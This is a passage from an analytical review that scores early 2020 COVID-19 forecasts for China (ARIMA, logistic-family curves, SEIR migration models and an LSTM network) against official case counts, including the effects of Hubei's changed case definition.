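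The paper gives the orders of its models inconsistently. Its table of specifications lists ARIMA(1,2,0) and ARIMA(1,0,4), while its text gives ARIMA(1,0,4) for cumulative cases and ARIMA(1,0,3) for new cases. Setting d = 0 treats cumulative cases as a stationary series that fluctuates around a fixed average, even though the total was rising. Over a long horizon, such a model would normally predict that the total falls by thousands of cases back to that average, though it can still give a sensible forecast over two days. ARIMA(1,0,4) also has five coefficients to estimate, plus any constant, from only 22 values.

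Johns Hopkins ended its daily count a few hours before WHO did, so its total for 11 February should be closest to the one in WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 12 February. The table compares the forecasts with that report and the next day's, first counting only laboratory-confirmed cases and then including the patients Hubei added under its new rule.

| Forecast | Value (95% interval) | Laboratory-confirmed | With Hubei's added patients |
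|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, 11 February | 43,600 (42,348 to 44,852) | 45,171 | not yet added |
| Cumulative, 12 February | 45,151 (42,085 to 48,218) | 46,997 | 60,329 |
| New, 11 February | 2,071 (1,305 to 2,836) | 2,068 | not yet added |
| New, 12 February | 2,418 (1,534 to 3,303) | 1,826 | 15,158 |

Against laboratory-confirmed cases, the forecasts did fairly well. The cumulative forecasts for 11 and 12 February were 3.5% and 3.9% too low. The 11 February total was only 319 cases above the interval, so a count that closed a few hours earlier, like that of Johns Hopkins, could have fallen inside it. But a cumulative forecast that assumed no new cases on 11 February would have been only 4.6% too low. The forecast of new cases was almost exact for 11 February and 32% too high for 12 February. With Hubei's added patients, the 12 February forecasts were 25% too low for cumulative cases and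 84% too low for new cases, and both outcomes were far outside the intervals.

The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. The cumulative forecast rises by 1,552 between 11 and 12 February, but the forecast of new cases for 12 February is 2,418. These figures should be equal. They differ because Benvenuto and colleagues fitted a separate model to each series and did not constrain the forecasts to match.

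The paper also predicts that the number of cases should plateau if the virus does not develop new mutations. This seems to be based on the shape of the curve up to 10 February rather than on the models. The two-day forecast has daily new cases rising, and a long-range forecast from the models would not normally level off at the current total. With d = 0, the total drifts back to its average, and with orders (1,2,0) and no constant, it ends up following a straight line. China's count did level off in March, but the world's kept rising.

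Benvenuto and colleagues recommended ARIMA models for daily monitoring, and forecasters later used them for many other countries. They also warned that their results depended on the case definition and could be compared with later data only if it stayed the same. By the time the paper came out on 26 February, both forecast dates had passed and the definition had changed twice.

### The change of case definition

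China issued the fifth version of its case definition on 4 February, but Hubei started to apply it only on 12 February, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, which tried to predict case counts from online posts. Hubei could then count patients diagnosed from a chest scan without a positive virus test, whom officials called clinically diagnosed cases. The province's health commission wanted these patients to receive the standard treatment for confirmed cases sooner, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020).

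Hubei reported 14,840 new cases for 12 February, including 13,332 that were clinically diagnosed. Under the old rule, it would have reported 1,508. The new patients had probably fallen ill days or weeks earlier, but the province counted them all on one day, so the daily series shows a false surge in infections. For 13 February, Hubei reported another 4,823 cases and removed 1,043 from its total after checking its records, according to the National Health Commission's *Feb 14* (2020) briefing.

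WHO did not adopt the new count immediately. From 13 to 16 February it reported only laboratory-confirmed cases for Hubei, and it asked China when the clinically diagnosed patients had fallen ill. For 15 February, WHO listed both 50,054 laboratory-confirmed cases in China and 66,576 cases in all, so forecasters could check their predictions against either figure, and the second was a third larger. On 17 February WHO switched to the larger count, which raised its headline figure for China to 70,635. The WHO series therefore jumps several days later than the Chinese one.

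The sixth version of the case definition, in force from 18 February, dropped the clinical category, according to Tsang and colleagues. New cases in mainland China then fell from more than 1,700 on 18 February to 394 on 19 February, partly because some earlier cases were removed from the count. Hubei's cities found 628 new cases on 19 February, but ten of them subtracted 279 clinically diagnosed patients who had since tested negative, so the province reported 349, according to the National Health Commission's *Feb 20* (2020) briefing. Anyone fitting a curve to the official daily counts that week would have seen an epidemic that surged on 12 February and nearly stopped a week later.

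The added patients seem to have been part of the same epidemic as the others. *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases* covered 29,886 laboratory-confirmed and 21,960 clinically diagnosed patients in Wuhan up to 24 February. The two groups had similar age distributions and epidemic curves, and the reproduction number fell below 1 on 6 February among confirmed patients and on 8 February among clinically diagnosed patients. Of the clinically diagnosed patients, 1.2% died, compared with 5.2% of the confirmed patients. The clinically diagnosed patients may have been less ill, and some, like the 279 who tested negative, may never have had the virus.

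The jump put every forecast of China's official total in doubt, but at least one had already failed under the old case definition. According to Feng and colleagues, Huang and colleagues predicted in early February that China would have between 37,000 and 44,000 confirmed cases in total. WHO's report of 12 February already gave 44,730 for China, before Hubei had added any clinically diagnosed patients. Anyone who checked the forecast a few days later would probably have blamed the new definition for the error.

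Modellers using data from after the change in case definition had to decide how to handle it. Feng and colleagues reset the starting parameters of their SEIR model. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* adjusted for the surge of 12 February but ignored the other revisions of the definition. It treated them as relatively minor because the counts did not jump when they came out. Tsang and colleagues' estimates suggest, however, that two January revisions also had large effects, but these caused no visible jump in the counts because cases were already growing fast.

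### Growth curves for Hubei and the other provinces

Roosa's team at Georgia State University submitted *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China* (Roosa, Lee and colleagues, 2020) two days before Hubei changed how it counted cases. They forecast cumulative cases 5, 10 and 15 days ahead by fitting three kinds of curve to the totals reported from 22 January to 9 February. They fitted Hubei and all other provinces combined separately, with 19 data points for each. All three curves extend the logistic curve, in which the number of new cases per day is C′ = rC(1 − C/K), where C is cumulative cases, r the growth rate and K the final total.

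The generalized logistic model changes this to C′ = rCᵖ(1 − C/K), the form given in *Approaches to Daily Monitoring of the SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak in Northern Italy*. The exponent p runs from 0, where the epidemic starts with a constant number of new cases a day, to 1, where it starts with exponential growth. The Richards model is C′ = rC(1 − (C/K)ᵃ). The exponent a lets the curve slow earlier or later than a logistic curve, which is symmetric around its peak. The sub-epidemic model treats the total as a sum of overlapping waves, so it can produce several peaks or a long tail.

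To get prediction intervals, the team generated 200 artificial data sets by adding random noise to the best-fitting curve, refitted the model to each, and simulated 30 futures from each refitted model. The middle 95% of these 6,000 curves formed the interval. This method accounts for noisy counts and uncertain parameters, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that the authorities change what they count.

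Roosa and colleagues fitted the curves to running totals because these looked more stable than daily counts, although King and colleagues had warned against this practice. The intervals for Hubei narrowed as the team added data between 5 and 9 February, while the estimate of the final total, K, was still falling. The team concluded that the epidemic had reached saturation in Hubei and elsewhere, and credited China's distancing measures. They stated that the forecasts assumed these measures would continue, which they did, so the forecasts can fairly be scored without adjustment.

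Their counts are dated by the day of the report, as WHO's are, so the two match day for day. The forecasts in the table run from the lowest to the highest of the three models' averages.

| Area and date | Forecast | Laboratory-confirmed | All confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubei, 14 February | 34,509 to 34,596 | 36,602 | 51,986 |
| Hubei, 19 February | 36,854 to 37,230 | no separate count | 61,682 |
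| Other provinces, 14 February | 11,317 to 12,118 | 11,946 | 11,946 |
| Other provinces, 19 February | 11,549 to 13,069 | 12,598 | 12,598 |

Outside Hubei, both outcomes fell within the range of the three models' forecasts. In Hubei, the forecasts for 19 February were about 40% too low. The 15-day forecasts for the two areas total 49,003 to 51,527 cases in China by 24 February. WHO had already counted 77,042 by 23 February.

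### How much of the error came from the definition

WHO listed Hubei's laboratory-confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases separately on 14 February. The middle of the forecast range was about 17,400 cases below the official total that day. Clinically diagnosed cases accounted for 15,384 of the difference, or 88%. The other 2,000 or so were a shortfall against the laboratory-confirmed count, the only count that existed when the team made the forecast.

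For 19 February, the effect of the new definition can only be estimated as a range, because WHO had stopped listing clinically diagnosed and laboratory-confirmed cases separately. The last separate figures, for 16 February, imply about 17,400 clinically diagnosed and 38,800 laboratory-confirmed cases in Hubei. The province added another 5,433 cases by 19 February. If all of these were laboratory-confirmed, the new definition explains 71% of the gap of about 24,600 cases. If all were clinically diagnosed, it explains 93%.

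The change in case definition caused most of the error, but the forecasts would have been too low without it. Hubei had 37,884 laboratory-confirmed cases by 15 February, more than any of the three models predicted on average for 19 February and already within the range forecast for 24 February. Measured by new cases, the five-day forecast was 21% to 22% too low even under the old definition.

The old, laboratory-confirmed count is also an imperfect benchmark, because doctors had less reason to order a virus test once they could register a patient from a scan. WDG Public Health (2020), a Canadian health unit, noticed that the reported death rate had fallen after the change and suggested that China was perhaps testing only the most severely ill. If so, the laboratory-confirmed count would have been higher without the new rule, and the models' own error would have been larger.

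The other provinces give a second check, because they never used the clinical category. The same three models, fitted to the same dates, were between 8% too low and 4% too high there after ten days. But a forecast of no new cases at all would have been only 19% too low, so new cases are the harder test:

| Error in new cases since 9 February | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Hubei after 5 days, laboratory-confirmed | 22% too low | 21% too low |
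| Other provinces after 5 days | 36% too low | 10% too high |
| Other provinces after 10 days | 44% too low | 20% too high |

The curves produced errors of this size without a large break in the data, so the models' shortfall in Hubei under the old definition was ordinary, but the 40% error in the cumulative total was unusual. The three models agreed much more closely in Hubei, where they were all wrong, than in the other provinces, where their range included the outcome. Their five-day forecasts for Hubei were within 87 cases of each other but about 2,000 below the count, which can easily happen when models share a family of curves and a data set.

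The shape of the curve is probably one reason the Hubei forecasts were too low. For Hubei, p was estimated at 0.99, which makes the generalized logistic model almost an ordinary logistic curve, with new cases falling as quickly as they rose. The forecasts implied only about 500 new cases a day between 14 and 19 February, but WHO reported 1,282 new laboratory-confirmed cases in Hubei on 15 February and 955 in its next report. Overloaded hospitals and laboratories were still diagnosing patients infected earlier, which slowed the decline in confirmed cases. In the other provinces, where p was 0.67, growth had been slower from the start and the backlog was smaller.

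The other provinces are only a rough guide to what would have happened in Hubei, because their case definitions also changed, though less. Roosa's team suspected that such a change caused a kink in Zhejiang's counts around 6 February, and did not know how much of the later decline was real.

### After the jump

Roosa's team stopped forecasting Hubei. They explained in their next paper, *Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China* (2020), that the new criteria would need detailed analysis before their models could fit the province's data. They forecast two other provinces instead, using data up to 13 February, and this time fitted the curves to daily new cases.

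The three models predicted between 1,290 and 1,304 cumulative cases in Guangdong by 18 February, and the actual count was 1,328. For Zhejiang, the generalized logistic and Richards models predicted 1,181 and 1,186, close to the actual count of 1,172. The sub-epidemic model predicted 1,405. This total was only 20% too high, but it implied 260 new cases in five days, when Zhejiang reported 27.

The team had advised readers to pay particular attention to the sub-epidemic forecasts, because the decline might be an artefact of the unstable case definition and that model allowed for another wave. This caution was reasonable a day after Hubei's jump, but the decline was real. WHO recorded that the provinces outside Hubei were together reporting 59 new cases a day by 19 February, down from 270 five days earlier.

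## February 2020: migration models that predicted China's peak

In February, two teams forecast when China's epidemic would peak and how large it would become, using SEIR models that, unlike extrapolations of case counts, included travel and lockdowns. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Modified SEIR and AI prediction of the epidemics trend of COVID-19*, used data up to 9 February to forecast the epidemic in the whole country and three provinces. Zhan, Tse and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and prediction of the 2019 coronavirus disease spreading in China*, used data up to the middle of the month to forecast it in 367 cities. Both teams' main forecasts assumed that strict controls would continue. In Hubei, which had most of the cases, the controls lasted until after the epidemic had faded, so those forecasts can fairly be compared with what happened.

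### How travel data entered the models

Both teams used Baidu Migration, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu that tracks the movements of mobile phone users and publishes the daily volume of travel between places. The figures are an index rather than a headcount, and Zhan and colleagues treated them as only a rough guide to how many people moved.

For each day from 1 January to 13 February, the model uses a grid with a row and a column for every city. The entry m_ij is the number of people who travelled from city i to city j that day. The model assumes that travellers are as likely to be infected as everyone else in the city they leave. If city i has P_i residents, of whom E_i are exposed, then E_i × m_ij/P_i exposed people arrive in city j. For example, if 20,000 of a city's 10 million residents are exposed and 50,000 residents travel to a second city, the model counts 100 of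 the travellers as exposed. It moves susceptible people in the same way, but it moves very few confirmed patients, because people could hardly travel after a diagnosis.

Yang and colleagues modelled the epidemic by province. They accounted for daily arrivals and departures in the susceptible and exposed groups, and assumed that all exposed arrivals came from Hubei. To estimate how many of Hubei's travellers were exposed, they divided each Hubei city's new confirmed cases by its population and multiplied the result by a correction factor.

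Travel data help explain how the virus reached other provinces, but they contributed much less to the forecasts. Travel out of Wuhan collapsed when the city closed, and in their main forecast for Hubei, Yang and colleagues set the province's migration to zero after 10 February. From then on, the forecast depended on how many people each infected person infected. Yang and colleagues reduced that number by assuming fewer daily contacts. Zhan and colleagues instead limited how many people in each city could ever catch the virus.

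### Contacts per person

Yang and colleagues split the SEIR model's transmission rate β into k, the number of people an infected person meets each day, and b, the probability of infecting each of them. They estimated b at 0.0525 and γ, the daily rate of recovery or death, at 0.154. They based both estimates on ten days of Hubei's cumulative case count, which rose from 45 on 16 January to 1,052 on 25 January, partly because detection improved.

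In this model, exposed people have no symptoms but are already infectious. The team assumed that each exposed person meets 15 people a day and so infects 0.787 people a day on average, while each person with symptoms is in quarantine, meets 3 people a day and infects 0.157.

The equations also contain a second number of contacts, r(t), which represents control measures. It is 15 before 23 January, 3 after that date, and 10 from 1 March, when the team expected China to relax its controls but not abandon them. The equations multiply β by r(t), although β already includes contacts. As printed, they imply that each exposed person infects 15 × 15 × 0.0525 = 11.8 people a day before the lockdown.

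We can use the reproduction number to check whether the team really calculated this. In the model, an infected person spends an average of 7 days exposed and 1/0.154 = 6.5 days with symptoms. Multiplying these durations by the number of people they infect per day gives the reproduction number under each of three readings of the equations.

| Reading of the equations | Before 23 January | After 23 January |
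|---|---|---|
| As printed, with both k and r(t) | 98 | 19.6 |
| r(t) replaces k | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| k stays, and r(t) counts as a fraction of its starting value | 6.5 | 1.3 |

The printed version is impossible, since early estimates of R₀ for COVID-19 went no higher than about 6.5. Removing the double count doesn't solve the problem, because the reproduction number still stays above 1 after the lockdown under every interpretation. With almost all of Hubei's 60 million people still susceptible, the epidemic would have grown until it had infected millions, but the published forecast for Hubei levels off at 59,578.

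The removal rate doesn't fit the published curves either. The national forecast has at most 4,169 new cases a day. If 15.4% of active patients recover or die each day, active cases can't exceed 4,169/0.154, or about 27,000, but the published peak is 59,764. Actual patients remained active much longer than the model's rate implies. On 17 February, 1,799 of about 58,000 patients recovered or died, which is 3.1%. Feng and colleagues used 3% in their later model of Wuhan.

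The printed equations and values therefore can't have produced the published curves. The team may have run different code or parameters, so the double count could be an error only in the write-up. The forecasts can still be compared with what happened, but the paper doesn't give enough information to work out exactly why they were right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues' drop in daily contacts from 15 to 3 was realistic, though slightly smaller than the drop found in a survey. Zhang, Litvinova and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in contact patterns shape the dynamics of the COVID-19 outbreak*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Wuhan and Shanghai between 1 and 10 February. They counted any touch, such as a handshake, or any in-person conversation of at least three words as a contact. Average daily contacts had fallen from 14.6 to 2.0 in Wuhan and from 18.8 to 2.3 in Shanghai. These figures are uncertain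 because people in Wuhan had to recall an ordinary December day weeks later, and some may have under-reported their current contacts because the government was enforcing distancing.

### A ceiling for each city

Giving every city its own rates of transmission and recovery would have required more than 1,800 parameters. To make the calculation manageable, Zhan and colleagues used one set of rates for all 367 cities and gave each city a single parameter of its own, δ, the share of its population that would eventually catch the virus. The model treats only that share as susceptible at the start, so in a city of 5 million people with a δ of 0.02%, only 1,000 people can ever be infected.

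The team kept the rates constant throughout the epidemic, so the model does not account for falling transmission. Growth stops only when the susceptible group runs out. In the best fit, an exposed person infects 0.587 people a day for 9.9 days and then, as a confirmed patient, 0.895 people a day for 16.6 days. That makes 20.7 infections per person, several times more than any published estimate for the virus. With a reproduction number that high, almost everyone in the susceptible group catches the virus, so a city's final total is δ times its population.

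So δ plays the same role as the final total K in a logistic curve. The model would produce a plateau in every city whatever the data, which affected only its height. The data can determine that height quite well once a city's new cases are falling, but while they are still rising, many different heights fit the counts almost equally well.

By 14 February, new cases outside Hubei had fallen for ten days in a row, according to a government white paper published by China Daily. Wuhan was much harder to forecast because its cases were still rising and the new case definition had just added thousands of patients at once. Zhan and colleagues also expected Wuhan's early counts to be wrong, so they let their model fit Wuhan less closely than other cities.

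### The peak and final size of the first wave

China's daily new cases peaked on 4 and 5 February, leaving aside the surge that the new case definition caused on 12 February. The cumulative total rose from 20,438 on 3 February (National Health Commission briefing, *Feb 4*, 2020) to 28,018 on 5 February (China Daily briefing, *Feb 6*), an average of 3,790 new cases a day. Daily new cases were down to 3,399 on 7 February (National Health Commission briefing, *Feb 8*, 2020) and 3,062 on 9 February (National Health Commission briefing, *Feb 10*, 2020).

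Active cases in mainland China peaked almost two weeks after new cases. They rose from 57,934 at the end of 16 February to a peak of 58,016 a day later, then fell to 57,805 the following day, according to the National Health Commission's briefings *Feb 17* (2020), *Feb 18* (2020) and *Feb 19* (2020). They continued to fall after that.

Active cases in Hubei peaked at 50,633 on 18 February, a day later than in the country as a whole, with 38,020 of them in Wuhan. On 19 February, the number of patients who left hospital in Wuhan exceeded the city's new cases for the first time.

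Mainland China had confirmed 80,653 cases by 6 March, 49,871 of them in Wuhan. By the end of April the total was 82,874, according to the National Health Commission's *May 1* (2020) briefing. Hubei had 68,128 of these cases, including 50,333 in Wuhan. The national figure includes 1,670 people who caught the virus abroad, whom the forecasts did not cover, and excludes people who tested positive without symptoms, whom the commission listed separately.

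On 17 April, Wuhan added 325 cases and 1,290 deaths to its figures. The National Health Commission (2020) attributed the undercount to the early surge of patients, which had overwhelmed hospitals. The revision raised the death count by half but the case count by only 0.6%, so it barely affects the scores of the case forecasts.

### The forecasts for China and three provinces

The table compares Yang and colleagues' forecasts with the official record. The totals for Guangdong and Zhejiang are approximate. They are based on the 18 February counts of 1,328 and 1,172, plus an allowance for the following week, when the team reported fewer than six new cases a day in each province.

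| Area | Forecast peak of active cases | Actual peak | Forecast total (95% interval) | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59,764 on 28 February | 58,016 on 17 February | 122,122 (89,741 to 156,794) | 82,874 |
| Hubei, under quarantine | 42,792 on 20 February | 50,633 on 18 February | 59,578 (39,189 to 66,591) | 68,128 |
| Guangdong | 1,202 on 20 February | | 1,511 (1,097 to 1,948) | about 1,350 |
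| Zhejiang | 1,172 on 20 February | | 1,491 (1,066 to 1,851) | about 1,200 |

The forecast for the whole country was 39,000 cases, or 47%, too high, and the actual total was below the forecast's interval. The three provinces together had 34,022 cases on 10 February, which the team put at 80% of the national total, so China had about 42,500. A forecast of no further cases after that date would have been about 40,000 too low, an error about as large as the national forecast's.

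The forecast was closer on the height of the national peak, at 3% too high, but only by coincidence. The team modelled cases under the old definition, so the forecast could not have accounted for the roughly 17,400 clinically diagnosed patients in the official count of active cases on 17 February. Without them, the peak would have been about 41,000, and this forecast would also have been 47% too high. The predicted peak was also 11 days late.

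The forecast for Hubei was better. It put the peak two days late and 15% too low, and the total 13% too low, with the actual total slightly above the forecast interval. If the clinically diagnosed patients are left out, Hubei's actual total falls to about 50,700, which makes the forecast 17% too high and puts the actual total well inside the interval. The forecasts for Guangdong and Zhejiang were about 12% and 24% too high, and both outcomes were inside the intervals.

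The provincial forecasts also contradict the national one. They add up to 62,580 cases. If the provinces they cover made up 80% of the country's cases, as they did on 10 February, the national total would be about 78,000, only 6% below the outcome. Scaling up the peaks in the same way works just as well, giving about 56,500 active cases on 20 February, three days after the real peak. The national forecast would require about 59,500 cases in the rest of the country, which had about 8,500 on 10 February and ended with about 12,000.

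Some of the agreement comes from errors that cancel, because the forecast for Hubei was below the official count and the other two were too high. The provincial forecasts are still much closer than the national one under the old definition, which excludes clinically diagnosed patients. China's total by that definition was about 65,500, so the scaled-up figure is 19% too high and the national forecast is 87% too high.

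Yang and colleagues suggested that new infections kept increasing nationally because many people were still susceptible. But in their equations, growth depends on the share of the population that is susceptible, not the number of susceptible people. That share was close to 100% in both Hubei, with 60 million people, and China, with 1.4 billion, so the number of susceptible people can't explain why the national forecast was so much higher than the provincial ones.

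The team had a better explanation for the late peak. They had assumed an incubation period of 7 days, which they called the midpoint of the reported range of 2 to 14 days, and later learned that the median was about 3. With shorter periods in the model, the epidemic peaked earlier and was smaller. But they also used 7 days for the provinces, so the 7-day assumption does not explain why the forecasts contradicted each other.

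### A neural network trained on SARS

Yang and colleagues made a second national forecast with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network that processes a series one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. They trained it to predict each day's new cases from the previous three days, using daily new cases from China's SARS epidemic between April and June 2003, which they had adjusted with an SEIR model and parameters for COVID-19. They then gave it the national counts for 22 January to 7 February 2020 and had it predict the following 80 days. From the fourth day of the forecast on, all its inputs were its own predictions.

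The network predicted 95,811 cases by the end of April, 16% above the official total and about 46% above the total under the old definition. Both errors were smaller than those of the national SEIR forecast, although the network used two fewer days of data. One likely reason is that China had also stopped the SARS epidemic with strict controls. The network was trained only on an epidemic that ended, so like a logistic curve, it was bound to predict that this one would end too. For the same reason, it would have forecast poorly in a country that failed to control the virus.

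The team called the match between the network's curve and the reported new cases from 22 January to 10 February remarkable, but only the last three of those 20 days tested its predictions, because the network had been given the first 17 as inputs. Likewise, both models put the peak in daily new cases before the end of the data, the network on 4 February and the SEIR model on 7 February.

### The forecasts for 367 cities

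Zhan and colleagues predicted that the number of infected people would peak between mid-February and early March in most cities. The peaks in Wuhan and in China overall fell within this window, but most cities outside Hubei probably peaked earlier. Active cases outside Hubei had fallen to 7,678 by 17 February and fell by another 506 the next day, while Hubei's were still rising.

The forecast for Wuhan was 105,244 cases (95% credible interval 64,297 to 146,191), more than twice the 50,333 that the city eventually confirmed. Wuhan had 42,752 confirmed cases on 17 February, so the forecast implied about 62,500 more, but the city added about 7,600.

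Zhan and colleagues considered their figure of 105,244 consistent with Wu and colleagues' January estimate of 75,815 infections. But that estimate covered all infections up to 25 January, confirmed or not, whereas Zhan and colleagues defined their infected group as confirmed cases and fitted it to the official counts. The number of confirmed cases turned out to be below their forecast interval. If the forecast is instead read as covering all infections, 105,244 is far too low and the outcome is above the interval, because antibody surveys imply at least 250,000 infections in Wuhan.

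The team's other forecasts were correct but undemanding.

| Area | Forecast share of the population infected | Share confirmed by the end of April |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | about 0.8% | 0.45% |
| Rest of Hubei | less than 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Rest of China | less than 0.01% | 0.001% |

In the rest of China, 0.01% of the population is more than 130,000 people, about nine times the number of confirmed cases. Once new cases had been falling for two weeks, the total was very unlikely to exceed an upper limit that high.

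The forecast of no new cases from mid-March was more specific and nearly right. Mainland China had fewer than ten new domestic cases each day from 11 to 17 March, and none on 18 March. Some occurred later, including six on 30 April, and travellers continued to bring the virus in from abroad.

Zhan and colleagues also expected the epidemic to end by June if the recovery rate kept improving. At the end of April the mainland had 599 active cases, 505 of them imported, and Hubei had none. Wuhan's last hospitalized COVID-19 patient had gone home on 26 April. The forecast was therefore about right for domestic cases, and Hubei's epidemic ended early.

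### When China lifted its controls

Outside Hubei, the authorities relaxed restrictions sooner than Yang and colleagues had assumed. According to the white paper published by China Daily, most provinces began to lower their emergency level on 21 February, and by 24 February the main provincial roads were open everywhere except in Hubei and Beijing. But people did not go back to meeting others as before. Zhao, O'Dell and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying human mixing patterns in Chinese provinces outside Hubei*, collected contact diaries from 354 people in 12 provinces between 3 and 23 March. Participants averaged 2.3 contacts a day, mostly at home, whereas Yang and colleagues had assumed 10 from 1 March. The sample was small, with more than half of the participants from Sichuan and many in their early twenties, but the average is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of four.

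Hubei stayed closed for much longer. On 24 March the provincial authorities announced that limits on outbound travel would end the next day in most of the province and on 8 April in Wuhan, according to China Daily's *Virus-hit Wuhan to lift outbound travel curbs on April 8*. Only people with a green health code, a colour-coded pass on their phones, could leave. AP (2020) reported that thousands of people boarded the first trains and planes out of Wuhan when its lockdown ended after 11 weeks.

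Yang and colleagues also modelled what would happen if Hubei ended its quarantine and people had ten contacts a day from 1 March. In this scenario, active cases reach a second peak of 47,144 (95% interval 36,305 to 58,484) on 11 March. Hubei was still under lockdown on that date. The carmaker Dongfeng Honda restarted some production lines in Wuhan as early as 11 March, according to Michigan Public (2020), but the authorities allowed only large companies that supplied critical resources to resume work. Because the assumed reopening did not happen, the absence of a second peak is not evidence for or against the projection.

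The rest of this scenario still matches the record better than the forecast that assumed quarantine. It has a first peak of 51,581 active cases on 18 February, the day Hubei peaked at 50,633, and a final total of 73,180, which is 7% too high. The match is accidental because the scenario's assumptions were false, a problem Howerton and colleagues warned about.

The two versions also differ before any reopening could have had an effect. New cases peak at 4,526 on 8 February in the reopening version and at 3,623 on 5 February in the quarantine version, but Yang and colleagues stopped Hubei's migration in the quarantine version only after 10 February, so something besides the reopening must also have differed.

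Other modelling suggests that a second wave was a reasonable prediction if people had ten contacts a day. *Risk estimation and prediction of the transmission of coronavirus disease-2019 (COVID-19)* modelled China outside Hubei and concluded that contacts had to stay below 30% of their normal level. Ten contacts a day is 67% of a normal 15, while the 2.3 that people reported in March is 12% to 16% of pre-epidemic levels in Shanghai and Wuhan.

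A forecast can also depend on very small differences in the assumed contact rate. *Transmission patterns of COVID-19 in the mainland of China* simulated relaxing isolation on 24 February and found that active cases kept falling with a contact rate of 4.334. With a rate of 4.394, only 1.4% higher, they rose to a second peak of 433,100 on 11 June. Forecasters could not have guessed the contact rate after reopening that precisely.

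Wuhan's reopening on 8 April did not test Yang and colleagues' scenario either. Almost no new cases followed, but hardly anyone in the city was still infectious by then, whereas in the scenario Hubei reopened with tens of thousands of active cases.

Wuhan also kept many precautions. Entertainment venues stayed closed until 12 June, and shops checked customers' temperatures (*Coordinated Management of COVID-19 Response*). *Decoding China's COVID‐19 'virus exceptionalism'* describes how the city used the health codes to quarantine people for 14 days if they were infected, suspected of infection or close contacts, and for 7 days if they lived in the same small neighbourhood unit. The city then tested nearly ten million residents (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020, *Post-lockdown SARS-CoV-2 nucleic acid screening*).

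### What a five-day delay would have changed

Yang and colleagues also ran their model with the 23 January controls starting five days earlier or five days later, and got these final totals.

| Area | Five days earlier | 23 January | Five days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40,991 | 122,122 | 351,874 |
| Hubei | 22,116 | 59,578 | 167,598 |
| Guangdong | 453 | 1,511 | 10,061 |
| Zhejiang | 453 | 1,491 | 10,061 |

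They concluded that a five-day delay would have made China's epidemic three times as large. This figure mostly reflects how fast the epidemic was growing in their model, since tripling in five days means doubling about every three. A five-day delay would have multiplied the total by about 1.7 with the 6.4-day doubling time in Wu and colleagues' January model, and by about 4.2 with Read and colleagues' 2.4 days.

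The ratio can't be checked against the record, because China didn't delay. The baseline forecast was 47% too high, but that doesn't necessarily make the ratio wrong, since an error that affects all three runs by the same factor cancels out. However, the printed parameters don't produce this ratio. On any of the readings above, they would multiply cases more than tenfold in five days.

The figures for at least one of Guangdong and Zhejiang are probably a copying error or the output of the wrong run. Guangdong has twice the population of Zhejiang and had its own travel data, yet the two provinces have identical totals in both the earlier and the later scenario, and identical peaks of 157 active cases in the earlier scenario. Two separate simulations would be very unlikely to agree exactly.

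Even if the ratio is correct, it applies only to the measures as a whole. The model represents them as a single drop in contacts on one day, together with the fall in travel, so it can't separate the effects of closing Wuhan, home quarantine and cancelled gatherings. It also assumes that people would have behaved normally for five more days, although many might have started to avoid others as the news spread.

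### When the forecasts appeared

Both teams finished after the national peak of 17 February.

| | Last case data | Finished or submitted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 9 February (neural network: 7 February) | 27 February | March 2020 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 13 or 16 February | 19 February | 27 October 2020 |

Yang and colleagues submitted their paper to the *Journal of Thoracic Disease* after another journal rejected it. The editors reviewed it internally within 24 hours and accepted it on 28 February. The paper predicted that active cases would peak that day, but they had already been falling for more than a week. The journal disclosed that one of the senior authors, Nanshan Zhong, was its unpaid editor-in-chief.

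The abstract still said that the epidemic should peak by late February, although a supplementary figure already plotted official data up to 25 February. The team wrote that the trend since their analysis had fitted their curve well, which was fair for Hubei but not for the country as a whole. Because they had seen the outcomes before submitting, readers also have to trust that the forecasts used no data from after 9 February.

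Zhan and colleagues posted their forecast as a preprint soon after the peak. They gave two end dates for their case data, 16 February in the abstract and 13 February in the results. The difference matters for Wuhan, where the count was changing rapidly in the days after the new case definition took effect.

A few more days of data could improve a forecast more than a detailed model could. In *A simple transmission dynamics model for predicting the evolution of COVID-19*, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used official counts up to 18 February and no travel data. They assumed that the daily growth rate of cumulative cases would keep shrinking exponentially, and fitted that decline separately in Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of the mainland. They predicted a total of 91,253 cases for the mainland, which was 10% too high, and 56,519 for Wuhan, which was 12% too high. Zhan and colleagues'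 much larger model had overestimated Wuhan's cases by 109%.

Starting late made the forecast easier, because China already had 74,185 confirmed cases on 18 February. The forecast was for about 17,100 more cases, almost twice the roughly 8,700 that followed. The predicted maximum of 62,794 hospital patients was 8% above the peak in active cases, which had occurred the day before the data ended. That maximum was the sum of the maximums for three areas that peaked on different days, and such a sum is always higher than the peak of the combined total.

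*Modeling the trend of coronavirus disease 2019 and restoration of operational capability* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) came even closer to Wuhan's total, forecasting 55,000 cases with an SEIR model that included quarantine and the temporary hospitals. But it put the turning point of the city's epidemic between 12 and 19 March. If that means the peak in active cases, those dates were more than three weeks too late. The article came out on 6 May, four weeks after Wuhan reopened.

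## March to May 2020: forecasts for the world, Italy and Sweden

The forecasts for China covered one outbreak that strict controls were already slowing. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, forecast confirmed cases for the whole world, where policies differed from country to country. At the end of January they used the ten daily totals that Johns Hopkins had published to forecast the next ten days. Ten days later, they added the new totals to their data and forecast ten more. They posted the forecasts on Twitter as they went, which shows that they made them before the outcomes were known. This is unclear for Yang and colleagues' forecasts.

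### Exponential smoothing in ten-day rounds

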